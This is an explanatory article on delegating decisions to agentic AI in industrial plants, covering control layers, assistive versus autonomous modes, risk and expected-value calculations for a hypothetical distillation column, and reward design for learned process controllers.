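# Agentic AI in industrial plants: handing decisions to systems that plan and act on their own

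## How plants are controlled, and what separates an agent from an assistant

An industrial agent is an AI system that chooses actions in a factory or process plant and carries them out without a person approving each one. It might change the target temperature of a reactor, reorder the jobs on a production line, or start a pump. "Agentic AI" is the general name for such systems. Assistive AI informs or recommends, but a person decides and acts. Plants have run on automatic control for about a century, and much of what happens inside them already happens without anybody's approval. Understanding what an agent changes therefore requires some knowledge of the controllers, screens and safety systems it joins.

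A distillation column, a tall vessel that separates a liquid mixture by boiling, illustrates most of how plants are controlled and how an agent differs from an assistant. Steam heats the liquid at the bottom, vapour rises past liquid flowing down, and the component that boils more easily collects at the top. Using more steam removes more of that component from the bottom product but costs more. In a hypothetical plant, the column normally uses 10 tonnes of steam an hour, within an allowed range of 8 to 12. The owners want an AI agent to reset the steam flow every 30 minutes, which comes to 48 decisions a day and 17,520 a year.

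### From the steam valve to the order book

At the lowest layer, a flow meter on the steam line, a controller and a valve form a control loop. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), a handbook from the US standards institute, describes how such a loop works. A sensor measures a physical property, the controller works out a correction from the measurement and a target value, called the setpoint, and an actuator such as a valve makes the change. If the setpoint is 10 tonnes an hour and the meter reads 9.8, the controller opens the valve slightly, reads the meter again and corrects again. This is a closed loop, because the result of each correction feeds into the next. In an open loop the output follows established settings, and in manual mode people control everything.

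The controller is a program that usually runs on one of two kinds of industrial computer. A programmable logic controller (PLC) runs a single machine or a small process. A distributed control system (DCS) links many local controllers on one site under a supervisory level, and is common in refineries, power stations and chemical works. Both belong to operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that monitor and move physical equipment.

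Control loops can be stacked. A temperature controller on the column may calculate how much steam the column needs and pass that figure down as the setpoint of the flow controller. Many plants add a further layer, advanced process control. AIChE's *Understand Advanced Process Control* explains that regulatory controllers handle each variable individually, while the advanced layer accounts for how a set of variables affects a whole unit. A column needs this because adding steam to adjust the bottom product also disturbs the top product. A common tool is model predictive control (MPC), which uses a mathematical model of the process to forecast the effects of several future moves, chooses the best sequence, makes the first move and then recalculates.

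Operators follow all this on control-room screens, where they read measurements, respond to alarms and type in new setpoints. One layer up, production-management software schedules batches and tracks materials, and a database called a historian stores years of measurements. At the top, business systems handle stock, purchasing and the orders that the column runs to fill, but they don't operate the valves directly.

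Engineers number these layers using the Purdue model, which the International Society of Automation (ISA) used as the basis for its ISA-95 standard. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, gives a current version in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which it wrote with other US agencies and partners in six other countries. That version puts sensors and valves at level 0, PLCs at level 1, the DCS and operator screens at level 2, production management and historians at level 3, and business networks at levels 4 and 5. The numbering varies between documents, so the meaning of an agent "working at level 2" depends on which document is used. The OPC Foundation's *ISA-95* summary, for example, puts the physical process at level 0, sensors and actuators at level 1, and PLCs and DCSs together at level 2.

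How fast each layer decides matters more than its number. Skogestad (2023), in *Advanced control using decomposition and simple elements*, describes five layers above the equipment in a typical process plant: regulatory control acts within seconds, supervisory control within minutes, optimisation of one part of the plant within hours, optimisation of the whole site within a day, and scheduling within weeks. Each layer sends setpoints to the one below. This works only if each layer is much slower than the one below it, so that the lower layer has settled before a new setpoint arrives. Otherwise the two layers can work against each other.

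The hypothetical agent fits easily into this scheme because it resets the setpoint only every half hour. An AI model that takes twenty seconds to reach an answer can keep to that schedule, but it is too slow to replace a flow controller that corrects the valve once a second, or 1,800 times between the agent's decisions.

The safety instrumented system (SIS) is separate from all these layers. It has its own sensors, logic and valves or switches, and its only job is to bring the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a dangerous limit. On the column, it might cut off the steam when the pressure climbs too high, regardless of the controllers' setpoint. Designers keep it separate so that a failure in the control system cannot also disable the protection. Historically, the two systems had no connection, though NIST notes that some modern designs let them communicate. CISA and its partners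 say that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT.

### Plants already act without asking

Process control became a discipline around 1920, when large continuous plants appeared. At first, Skogestad writes, operators ran these plants by hand, with one person for each valve, which soon became impractical. In 1939 the Taylor Instrument Company brought out a general-purpose controller that responded to the size of an error, its accumulation over time and its rate of change. Plants still use controllers of this design for most control tasks. Model predictive control (MPC) entered industrial use in the mid-1970s and was common in refining and petrochemicals by the end of the 1980s. Both kinds of controller make adjustments without a person approving each one.

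People kept two kinds of work that the devices did badly: slow economic decisions and the handling of abnormal situations. Software called a real-time optimiser can make the economic decisions by minimising the cost of feed and energy less the value of the products, but Skogestad observes that industrial plants usually have no such layer and leave these decisions to people or to simpler control logic. Alhazmi (2026), in *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management*, describes how a plant falls back on alarms, manual intervention by operators, or the SIS when a severe disturbance, worn equipment or a failed analyser breaks the assumptions behind the automatic layers. Agents are mostly candidates for these two kinds of work, so the relevant comparison is usually with an operator rather than a flow controller.

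Agents differ from earlier autonomous controls in the kind of choice they make. A flow controller can only open or close its valve by an amount that a formula determines. An agent told to reduce the column's energy use while keeping the product within specification might lower the steam a little, request a laboratory sample, find the bottom product drifting, reduce the feed, and restore the steam once the reading recovers. No engineer specified that sequence in advance. The agent might also read a delivery date from the business system and a record of fouling from the maintenance database before changing a setpoint on the DCS, which means it works across layers that designers have kept separate.

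MPC also plans several steps ahead, though each step only sets new values for the same few variables. *Industrial Agentic AI* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a general shift from fixed workflows and reactive responses towards planning, but adds that industrial applications are still at an early stage and often follow predefined workflows.

A system can be an agent even when its actions are restricted. In Alhazmi's experiments, a language model supervises a simulated chemical plant, the Tennessee Eastman process, which control researchers have used as a test case since the 1990s. The model may adjust nine setpoints within bounds, switch on two ready-made control functions, run one of four procedures that engineers have already checked, order a controlled shutdown, or do nothing. It cannot move a valve directly, and it acts at most twelve times in 48 hours. Although every action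 comes from a fixed list, the model decides what has gone wrong, which actions to take, in what order, and how large each change should be, and nobody specified those courses of action in advance.

### Three questions to ask of any system

Three questions sort most industrial AI into assistive and agentic. Who selects the action? Who carries it out? How wide is the choice?

| System | Who selects the action | Who carries it out | How wide the choice is | Result |
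|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance alert that flags a failing pump | A person | A person | The software only warns | Assistive |
| Chatbot that answers operators' questions | A person, perhaps on the chatbot's advice | A person | Any advice, no action | Assistive, unless it can also operate plant software |
| Conventional optimiser, such as MPC | Software, by minimising a cost that engineers wrote | Software | Values for a fixed set of variables | Disputed; usually counts as conventional automation |
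| Learned controller | Software, by a rule that training produced | Software | Usually values for a fixed set of variables | Agentic, though some would disagree |
| Language-model agent | Software | Software, by calling functions | From a couple of setpoints to a large set of tools | Agentic |

The optimiser is hard to classify because it selects and makes moves without a person's approval. Russell and Norvig define an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators, which would cover the optimiser and even a simple flow controller. CISA's guidance includes ordinary PLC logic and some safety systems in a category of AI without machine learning. The case for not calling the optimiser an agent is that engineers wrote its model, cost function and list of variables, and can repeat the calculation to see why the steam went up. A definition that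 included every controller since the 1920s would also be of little help to someone deciding which systems need extra care.

That argument also weakens the case for calling the learned controller an agent. If it only picks a steam flow between 8 and 12 tonnes an hour, it has the same range of choice as the optimiser. The difference is that its rule came from training and is stored in numerical weights that no engineer can read line by line. People who reserve "agentic" for open-ended planning and tool use will exclude the learned controller, while those who care about delegated authority will include it. The second view is more useful to a plant that is handing over a decision, because the software changes the steam flow on its own and the plant needs some way other than reading the rule to find out whether the changes are safe.

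A chatbot that only explains alarms is an assistant. If a small change in its permissions lets it file work orders or write setpoints without approval, it becomes an agent, even if the operator's screen looks the same.

Giving a system more choices also makes it harder to check. Engineers can examine a single setpoint with a floor and a ceiling across its whole range, but they cannot examine every sequence of actions open to an agent that may call thirty functions in any order.

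### A definition, and some loose usage

Software agents in industry are much older than language models. In the Contract Net Protocol of 1980, one program announces a task, others bid for it, and the announcer awards the work. Researchers built factory scheduling systems on such schemes, in which programs representing machines and orders negotiated by fixed rules.

Henkel, Gehlhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation-Model-Based Agents in Industrial Automation*, build on two older definitions of an agent. Wooldridge, in a standard textbook, describes an agent as a computer system that sits in some environment and can act there autonomously to meet its design objectives. The German guideline VDI/VDE 2653 describes a technical agent as an encapsulated piece of hardware or software with specified objectives for the control of a technical system. Henkel and colleagues add the foundation model,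 a model that developers train on broad data and can adapt to many tasks; large language models are the best-known kind. They define a foundation-model-based industrial agent as an encapsulated entity in an industrial system that can act autonomously to meet its specified objectives, with a foundation model central to how it interprets the situation, makes decisions, and selects and executes actions.

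The last requirement usefully excludes software that merely generates text. It also excludes most learned controllers, which contain no foundation model, so the definition covers only some of the systems to which plants may hand decisions. Its weakness is that it sets no threshold for "autonomous". Henkel and colleagues concede that some conversational systems for looking up knowledge are borderline, and suggest that later work distinguish degrees of autonomy. Even among the 88 published systems they accepted as agents, the most common purpose was assisting users.

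Other writers draw the boundary elsewhere. Ren and colleagues rank industrial agents on five levels: tool assistance, task execution, scenario expertise, autonomy across processes, and self-evolution. At the lowest level, the software retrieves documents, drafts reports and runs calculations, while people set the objectives and make the final decisions. By the three questions, this software is an assistant, but Ren and colleagues still call it an "agent." Vendors also describe some products as "agentic" when they only make recommendations. A buyer learns more from asking whether the product can write to the control system, and who has to agree before it does, than from the label.

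### Two families of agent

Learned controllers acquire their behaviour through reinforcement learning, usually in a simulation of the plant. The software tries an action, receives a score for the result, and gradually shifts towards actions that score well. For the column, the inputs would be temperatures, flows and purities, and the output a steam setpoint. *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (2023) points out that machine learning can replace a real-time optimiser by supplying setpoints, or replace MPC by supplying a feedback law (a rule that turns the current state of the plant into a control move). A learned controller handles only numerical inputs and outputs, and works only for the process it was trained on.

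Language-model agents are built on a general model that already handles text and code. Software around the model describes the plant's state to it, and the model replies with a structured command that other software checks and passes on. Rosenthal (2026), in *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, built an agent that closely resembles the invented one. Every five minutes, a language model receives measurements from a simulated distillation column and returns target purities for the top and bottom products, with a written reason. Conventional controllers make the fast adjustments, and the model never operates a valve directly. In Xia (2026), *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems*, the agents in a modular production system receive events as annotated text and send commands through a digital twin,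 a software counterpart of the equipment.

Both experiments use language models at lower levels of the plant than industry generally does. According to CISA, plants typically use predictive machine-learning models at levels 0 to 3 and language models mostly at the business levels, where they sometimes use data exported from the OT network.

### Four modes of working

A plant can give the same software very different amounts of authority. In shadow mode, the agent computes a steam setpoint every half hour from live data, but the operators neither see nor use it; engineers can later compare it with what the operators did. In advisory mode, the setpoint appears on the operator's screen as a recommendation, and the operator decides and acts. In approval mode, the agent prepares the change and carries it out only after a person approves. In autonomous mode, it makes the change without approval,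 and people supervise. It must then stay within its operating envelope, the range of values and rates of change that the plant allows. For the column, the envelope is 8 to 12 tonnes of steam an hour, with a limit on how quickly the flow may change.

Strictly speaking, the software is agentic only in autonomous mode. Changing a model's permissions can turn it from an assistant into an agent, so a claim that a plant "uses an agent" means little unless the reader knows the mode.

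The three questions have a mixed answer in approval mode, because the software selects the action and carries it out but a person can veto it. This mode fits the advice of CISA and its partners, who tell plants to limit AI's active control of OT without a human in the loop, because of safety concerns and delays in the AI's response. However, it takes up the operator's attention. An operator would have to respond to 48 approval requests a day from the hypothetical agent, or 288 from a system on Rosenthal's five-minute cycle.

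## Choosing which decisions to hand over

A plant chooses a mode for each decision rather than for the software as a whole. The same agent might reset the steam flow on its own but need approval to reduce the feed or order a repair. The plant therefore has to work out what would happen if the agent got each decision wrong.

### Tests for a candidate decision

The first test is the worst consequence the decision could have, because a bad enough one rules out delegation however well the decision does on other tests. On the hypothetical column, a poor steam setpoint usually wastes energy or puts the product outside its specification. The worst case is that pressure rises too high and the safety instrumented system (SIS) fails to cut off the steam. Engineers have to consider everything the agent's permissions allow, including actions they don't expect it to take.

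A decision can often be reversed only for a limited time. The plant can restore the old steam flow at the next decision, but it cannot recall product that has left in a tanker. A planner can cancel a work order until the technician takes the pump apart. A plant can sometimes make a decision safer by adding a delay, for example by keeping product in an intermediate tank until the laboratory has tested it.

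Autonomy is most useful when a decision must be made within minutes and the operator may be busy elsewhere. If operators have hours to act, the system can easily consult them. Decisions needed within a fraction of a second should be left to conventional control.

The plant also has to be able to measure the result. If the column has no online analyser and the laboratory tests the bottom product every eight hours, the agent makes 16 decisions between results and could make the same mistake in all of them before anybody noticed.

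An agent is more valuable, and easier to evaluate, when the decision it makes recurs often. A decision that comes up every half hour, or 17,520 times a year, justifies the engineering work and soon produces a record that engineers can study. An annual start-up is too infrequent to justify that work or to produce such a record quickly.

Conventional control may already do the job well. If model predictive control (MPC) keeps the column close to its cheapest steam flow, an agent can save little more. Henkel and colleagues think conventional algorithms are still better for well-defined computations such as scheduling and path planning. Language-model agents are more useful when the inputs are untidy, such as technicians' notes or a group of alarms that fits no known fault.

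Applied to six common decisions, the tests give rough starting points, which a particular plant may have good reason to change.

| Decision | Worst consequence, and whether the plant can undo it | Time and frequency | Measuring the result | Conventional method | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise a work order | Wasted visit or missed fault; the plant can cancel until work starts | Hours or days; frequent | Technician's findings | Fixed service intervals, often crude | Delegate routine orders |
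| Reschedule jobs | Late orders; the plant can change the plan until a job starts | Minutes to hours; daily | Delivery and changeover records | Scheduling software, often good | Let the agent call that software; delegate small changes |
| Hold or release a batch | A hold delays an order; a bad release can harm a customer | Minutes to hours; frequent | Laboratory test | Fixed quality limits | Delegate holds, keep releases |
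| Change a setpoint within limits | Product outside specification; usually reversible | Minutes; very frequent | Good with an online analyser | MPC, often good | Delegate if conventional control leaves a clear gain |
| Restart a machine | Injury to somebody working on it; irreversible | Minutes; varies | Immediate | Interlocks and a person's inspection | Keep with a person |
| Emergency shutdown | Fire or explosion if late; irreversible | Seconds; rare | Immediate | SIS, purpose-built | Do not delegate |

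Splitting a decision often helps, as the row on batches shows, and it also helps with shutdowns. The language model in Alhazmi's simulated plant may order a controlled shutdown, an orderly stop made while there is still time. The SIS has to work whether or not the model gives that order.

Many maintenance agents still only advise, even though work orders look like the easiest decision to delegate. *An LLM-Agentic Framework for Intelligent Work Order Management in Industrial Maintenance* (2026) describes an agent for chillers, the machines that produce cold water for cooling. The agent writes and runs code to analyse the equipment's data, then issues alerts and recommendations. Ren and colleagues also describe maintenance agents that recommend inspections, taking into account how critical the equipment is and what production needs. After the repair, the agents compare the machine's behaviour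 with its earlier condition, so the plant can measure whether the advice was good.

A plant can also divide authority between the system and people case by case within one type of decision. In *Physics-Grounded Multi-Agent Architecture for Traceable, Risk-Aware Human-AI Decision Support in Manufacturing* (2026), four agents answer questions about computer-controlled machining. One, called the critic, checks each proposed answer for physical plausibility, safety limits and missing evidence, and passes the case to a person when it cannot verify the answer. That system gives advice, but a plant could use the same arrangement to check actions. The weakness would be that no person sees a wrong answer that passes the checks.

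### When acting and waiting both cost

For some decisions, doing nothing is also dangerous. If an intruder may have reached the computers that control a process, restarting them could interrupt production for no reason, while waiting could let the intruder damage the process. *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems* (Le and Stadler, 2026) describes an agent trained to make this choice. The test plant is a software replica with two water tanks, a PLC for each tank, and three supervisory computers that can command both. Every 30 seconds, the agent reads six counts of network traffic, then does nothing, resets one computer, resets one tank's process, or resets everything. A reset reboots the target and changes its network address and login details, which locks the intruder out but can briefly interrupt operations.

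The agent learned by minimising a total penalty, using values that Le and Stadler chose. A tampered tank adds 10 for every 30-second period it stays that way. A supervisory computer adds 0.2 per period once the intruder has scanned it, 1.5 after a break-in, and 3.5 once the intruder has learned how it controls the tanks. Resetting a computer adds 2, and resetting a tank adds 3.

With these figures, leaving a tank alone for one more period has an expected cost of 10 times the probability that the intruder has tampered with it. Once that probability passes 30%, a reset costs less than waiting even one more period. If an operator took ten minutes to approve a reset, the delay would cost 200 for a tampered tank, compared with 3 for an unnecessary reset.

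The agent cannot see the intruder, so it has to estimate how far the attack has gone. The best version keeps 500 guesses about the state of the network and updates them as new traffic arrives. Le and Stadler ran it on the replica 20 times against each of three attack strategies, and it performed nearly as well as an agent with full knowledge of the network. One weakness, which Pogorelec (2026) points out in *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure*, is that the agent needs a model of how the attacker behaves to update its guesses. Le and Stadler used the same three strategies in training and did not study how the agent would handle others.

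The main reason to delegate here is speed. Le and Stadler note that security guidelines leave the response largely to human operators, but in their model an intruder needs only five successful steps to get from a first scan to tampering, which can take two and a half minutes. The case for delegation is weaker when it comes to the consequences of a reset, because the model assumes that a reset takes effect immediately and always has a cost of 3. A real process may take hours to restart, and rebooting a reactor's controller in the middle of a batch could interrupt its cooling. If the cost of a reset were 9, the 30% threshold would become 90%. Le and Stadler have not yet included operational safety, which would restrict what the agent may do. Until someone does that work, a plant might let such an agent reset a supervisory computer but leave the process itself to an operator, accepting the delay.

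### What the column agent would earn

The same kind of calculation works in euros for the hypothetical column. Suppose each of the agent's decisions saves €6 on average compared with the operator's, but 0.5% of them are errors that cost €500 each in spoiled product. The expected value, meaning the average over a very large number of decisions, is:

€6 − (0.005 × €500) = €3.50 per decision

€3.50 × 17,520 decisions = €61,320 a year

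Now suppose each decision also carries a one-in-a-million chance of causing an accident that costs €5 million:

€3.50 − (0.000001 × €5,000,000) = −€1.50 per decision

−€1.50 × 17,520 decisions = −€26,280 a year

A 90-day pilot would almost certainly miss this. The agent would make 4,320 decisions, with about 22 ordinary errors expected, enough for a fair estimate of their rate and cost. But the chance of seeing even one accident is about 0.4%, so more than 99 in 100 such pilots would show a profit of around €3.50 per decision. That average would be accurate for the trial, even though the expected result is a loss once accidents are included.

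Running the pilot for longer doesn't solve the problem. The agent breaks even when the chance of an accident is 0.7 in a million per decision. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below that, the column would have to run for about 4.3 million decisions without an accident, which would take some 245 years. A pilot may also be safer than normal operation if engineers choose a calm period, watch closely and step in early. Accidents tend to come from rare conditions, such as a failed sensor during a change of feed, that may never occur in a short trial. The estimate of accident risk has to come from an analysis of how an accident could happen and which safeguards would stop it.

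By this calculation, eliminating every ordinary error would add €2.50 per decision, while making the accident ten times less likely would add €4.50 and bring the agent back to a profit of €52,560 a year. A narrower operating envelope or a better independent safeguard could therefore be worth more than a more accurate model.

The accident figure should cover only the risk that the agent adds. If operators making the same decisions cause accidents just as often, the €5 applies to both options and cancels out. Averages in euros are also a poor way to treat deaths and injuries. A company that sets a maximum tolerable accident rate has to stay within it even when the expected profit is positive.

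### What plants delegate today

Henkel and colleagues surveyed work on language-model agents and related systems published up to September 2025. They screened 2,341 publications, kept the 88 that described an actual implementation or case study, and graded each system on the technology readiness scale, which runs from basic principles at level 1 to operational use at level 9. Sixty-six of the 88 (75.0%) were at levels 4 to 6, which cover prototypes and early validation. Only eight (9.1%) reached levels 7 to 9. Level 7 covers system prototypes, so the number in everyday use may be smaller.

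These systems more often help people than run equipment. Henkel and colleagues counted 230 purposes, since one system can have several. Assisting users was the most common, with 71 (30.9%), while control accounted for 23 (10.0%) and scheduling for 11 (4.8%). In an earlier survey of conventional industrial agents, planning made up 35.6% of purposes, compared with 6.5% here. Henkel and colleagues suggest that the unreliability of foundation models may explain part of the drop in planning.

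The survey probably understates industrial use. Henkel and colleagues acknowledge that companies may keep working systems confidential or have little reason to publish them. The survey also leaves out most learned controllers, including those that the Japanese automation company Yokogawa has deployed in chemical plants. But the evidence from factories is thinner than the total of 88 publications suggests, because only 19 concern production and manufacturing control. The largest group, with 34, covers areas such as power grids, cloud computing and transport.

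Surveys of companies give much higher figures because they count AI of any kind. Bitkom (2025), Germany's digital industry association, found that 42% of 552 manufacturers with at least 100 employees used AI in production, and another 35% planned to. Hannover Messe's *Ahead of the Curve* (2026) reports a survey by the network equipment company Cisco that put the share at nearly two-thirds, but it included only about 100 respondents from Germany. Bitkom (2026) found that 97% of industrial companies used at least one application of "Industrie 4.0", the German term for digitally connected manufacturing, with AI among the most common. Such surveys count both a camera that spots scratches and an agent that moves a valve as AI, so none of these percentages gives the share of plants that let software act without approval.

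Rockwell Automation, an American maker of control equipment, runs a plant in Singapore that makes more than 1,000 products and changes over its lines more than 20,000 times a year. Technicians there use an AI assistant to fix stalled machines, according to *Rockwell Automation pairs AI with decades of shop floor know-how* (Lim, 2026). The assistant draws on workers' expertise, manufacturing data and the machines' manuals. Manufacturing Magazine (2026) lists other tools for maintenance advice and for tracing the causes of defects, along with mobile robots that carry material through a "lights-out" warehouse, which runs without people. Letting the robots act while the other tools mostly advise fits the tests, since a robot's wrong turn there does limited harm and the plant can usually correct it.

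The Singapore plant's results don't show how much the agents contributed. ABI Research reports 43% more units per person-hour and 35% fewer defects. Control Global's *Rockwell Automation looks within to transform manufacturing* quotes a Rockwell manager who put the gains at 33% in labour efficiency and 25% in quality. The two accounts may use different measures or periods. Both credit a broad programme, which ABI Research says comprised more than 50 digital and AI tools.

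At a Siemens electronics factory in Erlangen, Germany, agents simulate how a rush order would affect costs, supplies and existing orders, so that a planner doesn't have to query each system. NVIDIA (2026), which supplies the underlying design, says the system can save up to 20% of costs, though this is a vendor's figure for potential savings. NVIDIA's worked example for a circuit-board line shows a useful way to divide authority. When an inspection camera flags a board, agents inspect it again, arrange for a robot to take it to a repair station, investigate the cause and write a report recommending a corrective action. The agents handle the transport, which NVIDIA demonstrates partly in simulation, but the example ends before anybody changes the production line. Each plant defines which decisions need an operator's review.

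Some of the newest agents work on engineering tasks instead of live operations. In December 2026, Rockwell Automation (2026) demonstrated an agent that writes PLC code on a computer inside the plant, without sending data to an outside service. Industrial News' *Lifting the AI fog from Hannover Messe 2026* judged that the strongest AI examples at that year's trade fair were practical tools for jobs such as engineering, robot training, commissioning, quality and logistics.

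### The dispute over delegating now

One argument for keeping production AI advisory is that its answers can be inconsistent. IIoT World's *How Much Should Factory AI Do on Its Own?*, based on interviews with executives at the industrial data company HighByte, argues that a language model asked the same question a thousand times will give a different and probably wrong answer at least once. HighByte's own software has manual, assisted and autonomous modes. In the assisted mode, which customers use in production, the AI proposes changes that cover about 80% of the configuration work, and an operator reviews each one. HighByte's chief technology officer, Aron Semle, said of the autonomous mode, "I don't think we're totally ready for it."

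Software that advises staff but doesn't control the process can also provide much of the benefit. At the drug company Bayer, an agent retrieves production reports that staff used to enter a clean room to get. Engineers built tools that limit which data the agent can request. The eye-care company Alcon used HighByte's software to set up predictive maintenance and quality monitoring across a contact-lens plant in less than a month. Its engineers had expected this to take a year.

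Thorsten Wuest and Mojtaba Farahani, manufacturing researchers at the University of South Carolina, describe a framework in which a human expert checks each step of the agents' work. One agent might collect and clean a machine's data, and another might analyse it and suggest an action. Farahani says in the university's *AI that assists, not replaces* that experts provide judgement, accountability and final approval, which agents cannot fully provide. Wuest points out that a mistake in manufacturing can kill someone. A more accurate model would make fewer mistakes but would not settle who is responsible for them. Government cybersecurity agencies also advise plants to keep a person in the loop.

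Supporters of autonomy can reply that plants have delegated control decisions for a century, and that a recommendation has no value until somebody acts on it. In Controls, Drives & Automation, Cyril Perducat of Rockwell says of agentic AI, "Instead of providing information, it drives an action." Yokogawa's controllers show that at least some companies let AI act on live processes. Approval also becomes harder as agents multiply. IIoT World itself expects thousands of agents on the factory floor, perhaps tens of thousands. If 1,000 of them each made 48 proposals a day and each review took 30 seconds, the reviews would take 50 people eight hours a day. Reviewers under that pressure would probably start approving proposals without reading them, so human approval would still delay decisions but give the plant little protection.

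*Agent Manufacturing* (2026) describes a factory in which agents work out how to coordinate as they go, while people govern the system instead of operating it. This goes well beyond what existing deployments demonstrate. The success of a learned controller that adjusts a few numbers, or a robot that crosses a warehouse, is weak evidence that an agent with an open-ended choice of actions would work.

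The evidence for staying advisory has limits too. HighByte sponsored the IIoT World article, and the article's three modes govern an agent that configures data connections, not one that runs a process. Bayer's success with production reports is weak evidence about whether an agent could safely control a steam flow. Occasional errors don't by themselves rule out handing over control either. One error in a thousand would mean about 18 bad steam setpoints a year, costing around €8,800 at €500 each, against savings of about €105,000. The plant could tolerate these errors if it could detect and correct each one.

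The argument about accountability is also less decisive than it looks. Engineers answer for a flow controller's design and limits although nobody approves each of its movements, and managers could answer for an agent in the same way. The risk of a rare, severe accident is a better reason to wait, because neither a successful trial nor a year of profitable operation can rule it out. Given the figures above, the column's owners should let the agent only recommend actions until a hazard analysis gives them good reason to believe that the added chance of a €5 million accident is well below 0.7 in a million per decision.

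## Controllers that learn to run a process

The column agent reads numbers and returns a number, so a learned controller would suit it better than a language model. How well reinforcement learning works depends heavily on the formula that scores each action and, usually, a simulator of the plant, both of which people build beforehand.

### Learning to fill a tank

*Applying Reinforcement Learning to Real Equipment System for Process Control* (Takami, Asahizawa and Matsubara, 2020) describes a small experiment at Yokogawa on a training rig in which water runs down through three tanks. The task was to keep the lowest tank 30% full by adjusting a valve that feeds the highest one. This is hard to do by hand because the water takes time to reach the lowest tank.

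The state is the set of measurements that the controller receives, here three tank levels, two flows and the valve's position. The action is the change the controller makes, here moving the valve by −3, −1, 0, 1 or 3 percentage points every two seconds. The policy is the rule that turns a state into an action. *Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Processes* (2024) distinguishes deterministic policies, which always give the same action in the same state, from stochastic ones, which give each action a probability. Some randomness helps during training, because the software can't find a better action without trying it.

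After each action, the software calculated a reward:

reward = 0.1 × (30 − |level − 30|)

An empty tank earns 0 and a tank at exactly 30% earns 3. Training aims for the highest total reward over time, so a move that earns little now can still be worth making. Later rewards usually count for less, because each step of delay multiplies them by a discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1. On the column, with a decision every half hour, a γ of 0.99 gives a reward one day away 62% of its full weight. A γ of 0.9 gives it 0.6%, so damage that took a day to appear would have almost no effect on training.

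Each trial on the rig started with an empty tank and lasted 200 steps, after which the algorithm updated the policy. After 30 trials, or about four hours, the controller had learned to open the valve fully at the start and begin closing it before the water reached the target. The level settled in 82 seconds. A PID (proportional–integral–derivative) controller, the type that plants use for most control tasks, took 208 seconds because it overshot.

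The PID controller was more accurate once it settled, though, averaging 29.96% against 31.36% for the learned one. The reward may partly explain this, since a level 1.36 points too high still earns more than 95% of the maximum score. The speed comparison also somewhat favors the learned controller, because Takami and colleagues tuned the PID controller by a 1942 method that tends to produce overshoot. More careful tuning might have narrowed the gap.

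In another test, the learned controller received one set of readings per step instead of four. It never settled, and the water level averaged 26.56% with a spread of about 12 points. A single set of readings probably didn't show how fast the water was rising. Leaving important information out of the state can make a controller fail even when the algorithm and the reward stay the same.

Engineers can drain and refill a tank 30 times to train a controller, but they can't let software experiment on a working distillation column. Instead, they train the policy in a simulator built from design data and operating records. They then test the policy and freeze it, so the numbers inside it stop changing. In live use, the computer reads the measurements, applies the frozen policy and sends out a setpoint or valve position. If the controller kept learning, it would have to try new actions on the live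 process, and the plant would soon be running a rule that nobody had tested.

### A reward for the column

For the invented column, a reward has to trade steam against purity. Suppose steam costs €30 a tonne, so that each tonne an hour costs €15 over a half-hour decision. The bottom product may contain at most 1% of the component that boils more easily. At 10 tonnes an hour it contains 0.8%, and the figure halves with each extra tonne. Product outside the limit costs €500 per half hour, the same as an ordinary error in the earlier calculation. A simple reward is:

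reward = −(€15 × steam flow) − (penalty if impurity is above 1%)

The best steam flow depends on the penalty. Here are the rewards with the correct penalty of €500, and with a penalty of €5 that somebody has typed by mistake:

| Steam (tonnes an hour) | Impurity | Reward with €500 penalty | Reward with €5 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3.2% | −620 | −125 |
| 9 | 1.6% | −635 | −140 |
| 10 | 0.8% | −150 | −150 |
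| 11 | 0.4% | −165 | −165 |
| 12 | 0.2% | −180 | −180 |

Of these five flows, 10 tonnes scores best with the correct penalty, but 8 tonnes scores best with the wrong one. Any penalty below €30 has the same effect. The controller would then save €30 of steam but spoil €500 of product every half hour, a net loss of €22,560 a day. Nothing in the training would look wrong, because the software would have found the highest score available. The operating envelope wouldn't prevent the mistake either, because 8 tonnes is within it.

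Even the €500 penalty can produce bad behaviour. If the feed changes so severely that 12 tonnes of steam would still leave 1.2% impurity, the product fails whatever the controller does. Using 12 tonnes then scores −680 and using 8 tonnes scores −620, so the controller scores better by cutting the steam just when the column needs it most. This is sensible only if all failed product is equally worthless, and it may not be. The plant might be able to blend product that only just fails, while very impure product could upset the next unit. A penalty that grows with the impurity fixes this, but engineers must then choose how steeply it rises. They may also need terms that discourage large swings in steam, which disturb the rest of the plant.

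Takamitsu Matsubara, who helped develop Yokogawa's algorithm at the Nara Institute of Science and Technology (NAIST), calls the design of the reward the key to reinforcement learning. One quick check before training starts is to work out by hand, as in the table, which behaviour scores best in a few situations, including bad ones. A badly weighted cost function also leads to bad moves in model predictive control (MPC), but engineers can change a weight there and see the effect at once, whereas a learned controller needs retraining.

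### What the conventional alternatives need, and what engineers can prove

A PID controller needs a measurement, a target and three tuning numbers. Its integral term keeps adjusting as long as any error remains, which is why the water on the rig ended up almost exactly at 30%. Engineers with even a rough model of the loop can calculate how far the process can change before the loop becomes unstable. However, PID handles only one variable at a time, and it copes poorly with several disturbances at once or frequent changes of target, according to Yokogawa (2022).

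Besides its process model, MPC needs a cost function and a list of limits. If the model is accurate and the designers set suitable conditions for the end of each forecast, they can prove that the process will stay stable and within its limits. The proof covers the model, so its value for the plant depends on how well the model matches the plant. Zhu, Takami and colleagues point out in *Alleviating parameter-tuning burden in reinforcement learning for large-scale process control* that modern controllers need high-quality models, and that engineers must identify the model again when performance degrades. MPC also required heavy calculation, though this matters little for a decision made every half hour. *Simulation-Based Learning of Cost-To-Go for Control of Nonlinear Processes* (2004) tried to reduce the calculation by learning future costs in advance.

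Reinforcement learning does most of its calculation during training. According to *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025), it can find an approximately optimal policy by sampling, without a complete mathematical description of the process. This advantage is limited because the samples usually come from a simulator, which is itself a model. Engineers do gain more freedom in the kind of model they use. MPC needs a model it can solve quickly and repeatedly, while a learning algorithm only has to run the simulator and record the results.

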